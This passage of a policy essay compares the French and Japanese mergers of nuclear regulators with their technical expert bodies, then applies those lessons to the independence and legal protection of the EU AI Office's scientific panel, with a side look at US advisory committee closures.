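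The government's main argument for the merger was speed. When two organisations work on a file, they have to agree on the questions, exchange formal letters and sometimes settle which task comes first. A single management can set priorities for the analysts and the officials who prepare decisions, move scarce specialists between the two groups and recruit for both.

Merging a regulator with its technical support organisation (TSO) cannot shorten the analysis. Suppose calculations and waiting for the operator's answers take eight months of a ten-month assessment, and correspondence between the TSO and the regulator takes the other two. The merger could save at most two months, and reorganising the staff might cause longer delays than that in the first few years.

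IRSN's staff and other opponents of the merger worried most about losing the separation between analysis and decision. Because IRSN could publish its opinions first, ASN had to explain any disagreement in public. In the fictional reactor example, a separate TSO calculates that the fuel might reach 1,220 °C and sends the regulator a signed opinion. In a merged organisation, the analyst might instead mention the figure to the official drafting the decision, who points out that the generators usually start faster. They agree to use the lower figure, which may be correct. Nobody has suppressed the first calculation, but it never appears in a published document, so outsiders cannot check whether the analyst was right to give way.

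To prevent this, the law distinguishes the people responsible for an expert assessment from those responsible for preparing the decision. It leaves much of the detail to ASNR's internal rules, including how the authority publishes its experts' opinions. These safeguards are useful, but ASNR's leaders both adopt the internal rules and take the most important decisions. IRSN was a separate organisation with its own director and had a statutory duty to publish.

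ASNR has existed for less than two years, so the absence of a serious accident is weak evidence that the merger has worked. Speed is easier to judge, because ASNR could compare how long similar files took before and after the 2025 merger. IRSN's 179 expert opinions for ASN in 2024 are also a baseline for the amount of analysis, if ASNR still counts opinions in the same way.

An auditor could test the experts' candour by looking for decisions that depart from their published advice. A few such decisions each year, with reasons given, would suggest that the experts still write what they think. If there were none, the experts and decision-makers might agree, or they might be settling their differences before publication. Keeping dated drafts of the experts' conclusions would help the auditor find out which.

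### Japan's merger had a different purpose

Japan absorbed its technical support organisation (TSO) because the old arrangement had provided too little expertise and independence. The Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), founded in 2003, inspected plants and analysed accidents for the nuclear regulator of the time. That regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and many of its officials were generalists who changed posts every few years.

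After the Fukushima accident in 2011, critics found that JNES had depended heavily on the companies it inspected. Its inspectors had used inspection documents that the operators had drafted, so an operator could leave out an awkward test. JNES had its own specialists and was separate from the regulator, but that separation did not prevent companies from capturing it through the information they supplied.

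In September 2012, Japan created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a new regulator outside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The authority absorbed the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES) in March 2014 to get its own technical staff. It could then question operators' analyses without relying on another organisation to interpret the answers.

France and Japan both merged their expert bodies into the regulator, but France had more to lose. IRSN had its own research programme and published opinions that could embarrass the regulator. JNES had less independence to protect, and the new Japanese regulator badly needed people who understood reactors. But bringing JNES's employees into the regulator could not by itself stop them from relying on operators' documents, so the authority also had to change how they inspected.

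The EU's AI Office resembles the merged regulators because its safety unit is already part of it. A separate testing organisation would give the EU the independence that France gave up, but the unit has only 38 people, so Japan's argument for keeping specialists together seems stronger for now.

### Closing a committee

*Trump cuts target federal advisory boards* (Riddle, 2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had terminated or suspended more than 100 federal advisory committees. Former members told the American broadcaster NPR that agencies such as NASA had become less accountable to the public and the people affected by their work. Some of the committees may have been inactive or duplicated others, so the number alone doesn't show how much good advice the government lost. But closing a committee also removes a regular occasion on which the agency has to explain its work to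 outsiders in public.

Agencies create many American advisory committees at their own discretion. Officials can end such a committee by not renewing its charter, which normally expires after two years under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The ACRS is established by statute, which is presumably why the president ordered its work cut rather than ordering the committee closed.

A statute doesn't necessarily protect a committee's members. In June 2025 the American health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises on vaccines and appointed others. Several laws on paying for vaccines refer to the committee's recommendations, so replacing its members gave Kennedy more influence than closing it would have. The NRC's commissioners could change the ACRS more gradually by not reappointing members when their four-year terms end.

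### How well the law protects the EU panel

The EU panel has better legal protection than the committees that American agencies closed. The AI Act requires the Commission to establish a panel of independent experts (Article 68), sets out the panel's main tasks, and lets it send qualified alerts (Article 90). The Commission cannot remove these provisions alone. It would have to propose an amendment, and both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, would have to adopt it.

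Most of the details that make the panel effective are in the Commission's implementing regulation. The Commission can amend the regulation after a committee of member states' representatives votes on the change, which a large enough majority can block. Parliament can object that the Commission has exceeded its powers but cannot veto the change.

| Feature of the panel | Where the rule is | Who can change it |
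|---|---|---|
| Its existence and independence from providers | AI Act | Parliament and Council, on a proposal from the Commission |
| Its power to send alerts | AI Act | Parliament and Council, on a proposal from the Commission |
| Number of members and length of terms | Implementing regulation | Commission, with the member states' committee |
| Votes needed for an alert, and the AI Office's deadline | Implementing regulation | Commission, with the member states' committee |
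| Publication of opinions | Implementing regulation | Commission, with the member states' committee |
| Number of paid tasks | Requests and yearly budgets | AI Office, within the money available |
| Who stays on the panel | Decisions on renewal | Commission |

For example, the Commission could require a two-thirds majority for an alert instead of a simple majority. An alert would then need 40 votes instead of 31, although the power in Article 90 would formally remain. The Commission could also make improvements this way, such as requiring the AI Office to give reasons when it closes an alert, without waiting for Parliament and the Council to amend the Act.

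The panel is least protected against having too little to do, because it has no equivalent of the ACRS's compulsory reviews. If the office requested no opinions for a year, whether because of a tight budget or a lack of interest, the panel would still exist, as the Act requires. Its members could work on alerts without pay, but many would probably spend their time on something else.

The Commission could also weaken the panel through reappointments. It appointed all the members on 1 June 2026 for two years, so their terms should end together in mid-2028. If it disliked the panel's advice, it could then replace most of the members without dismissing anyone or publishing a reason. Staggering the terms so that half ended each year would make this harder to do in one step and leave 30 experienced members to teach the new ones.
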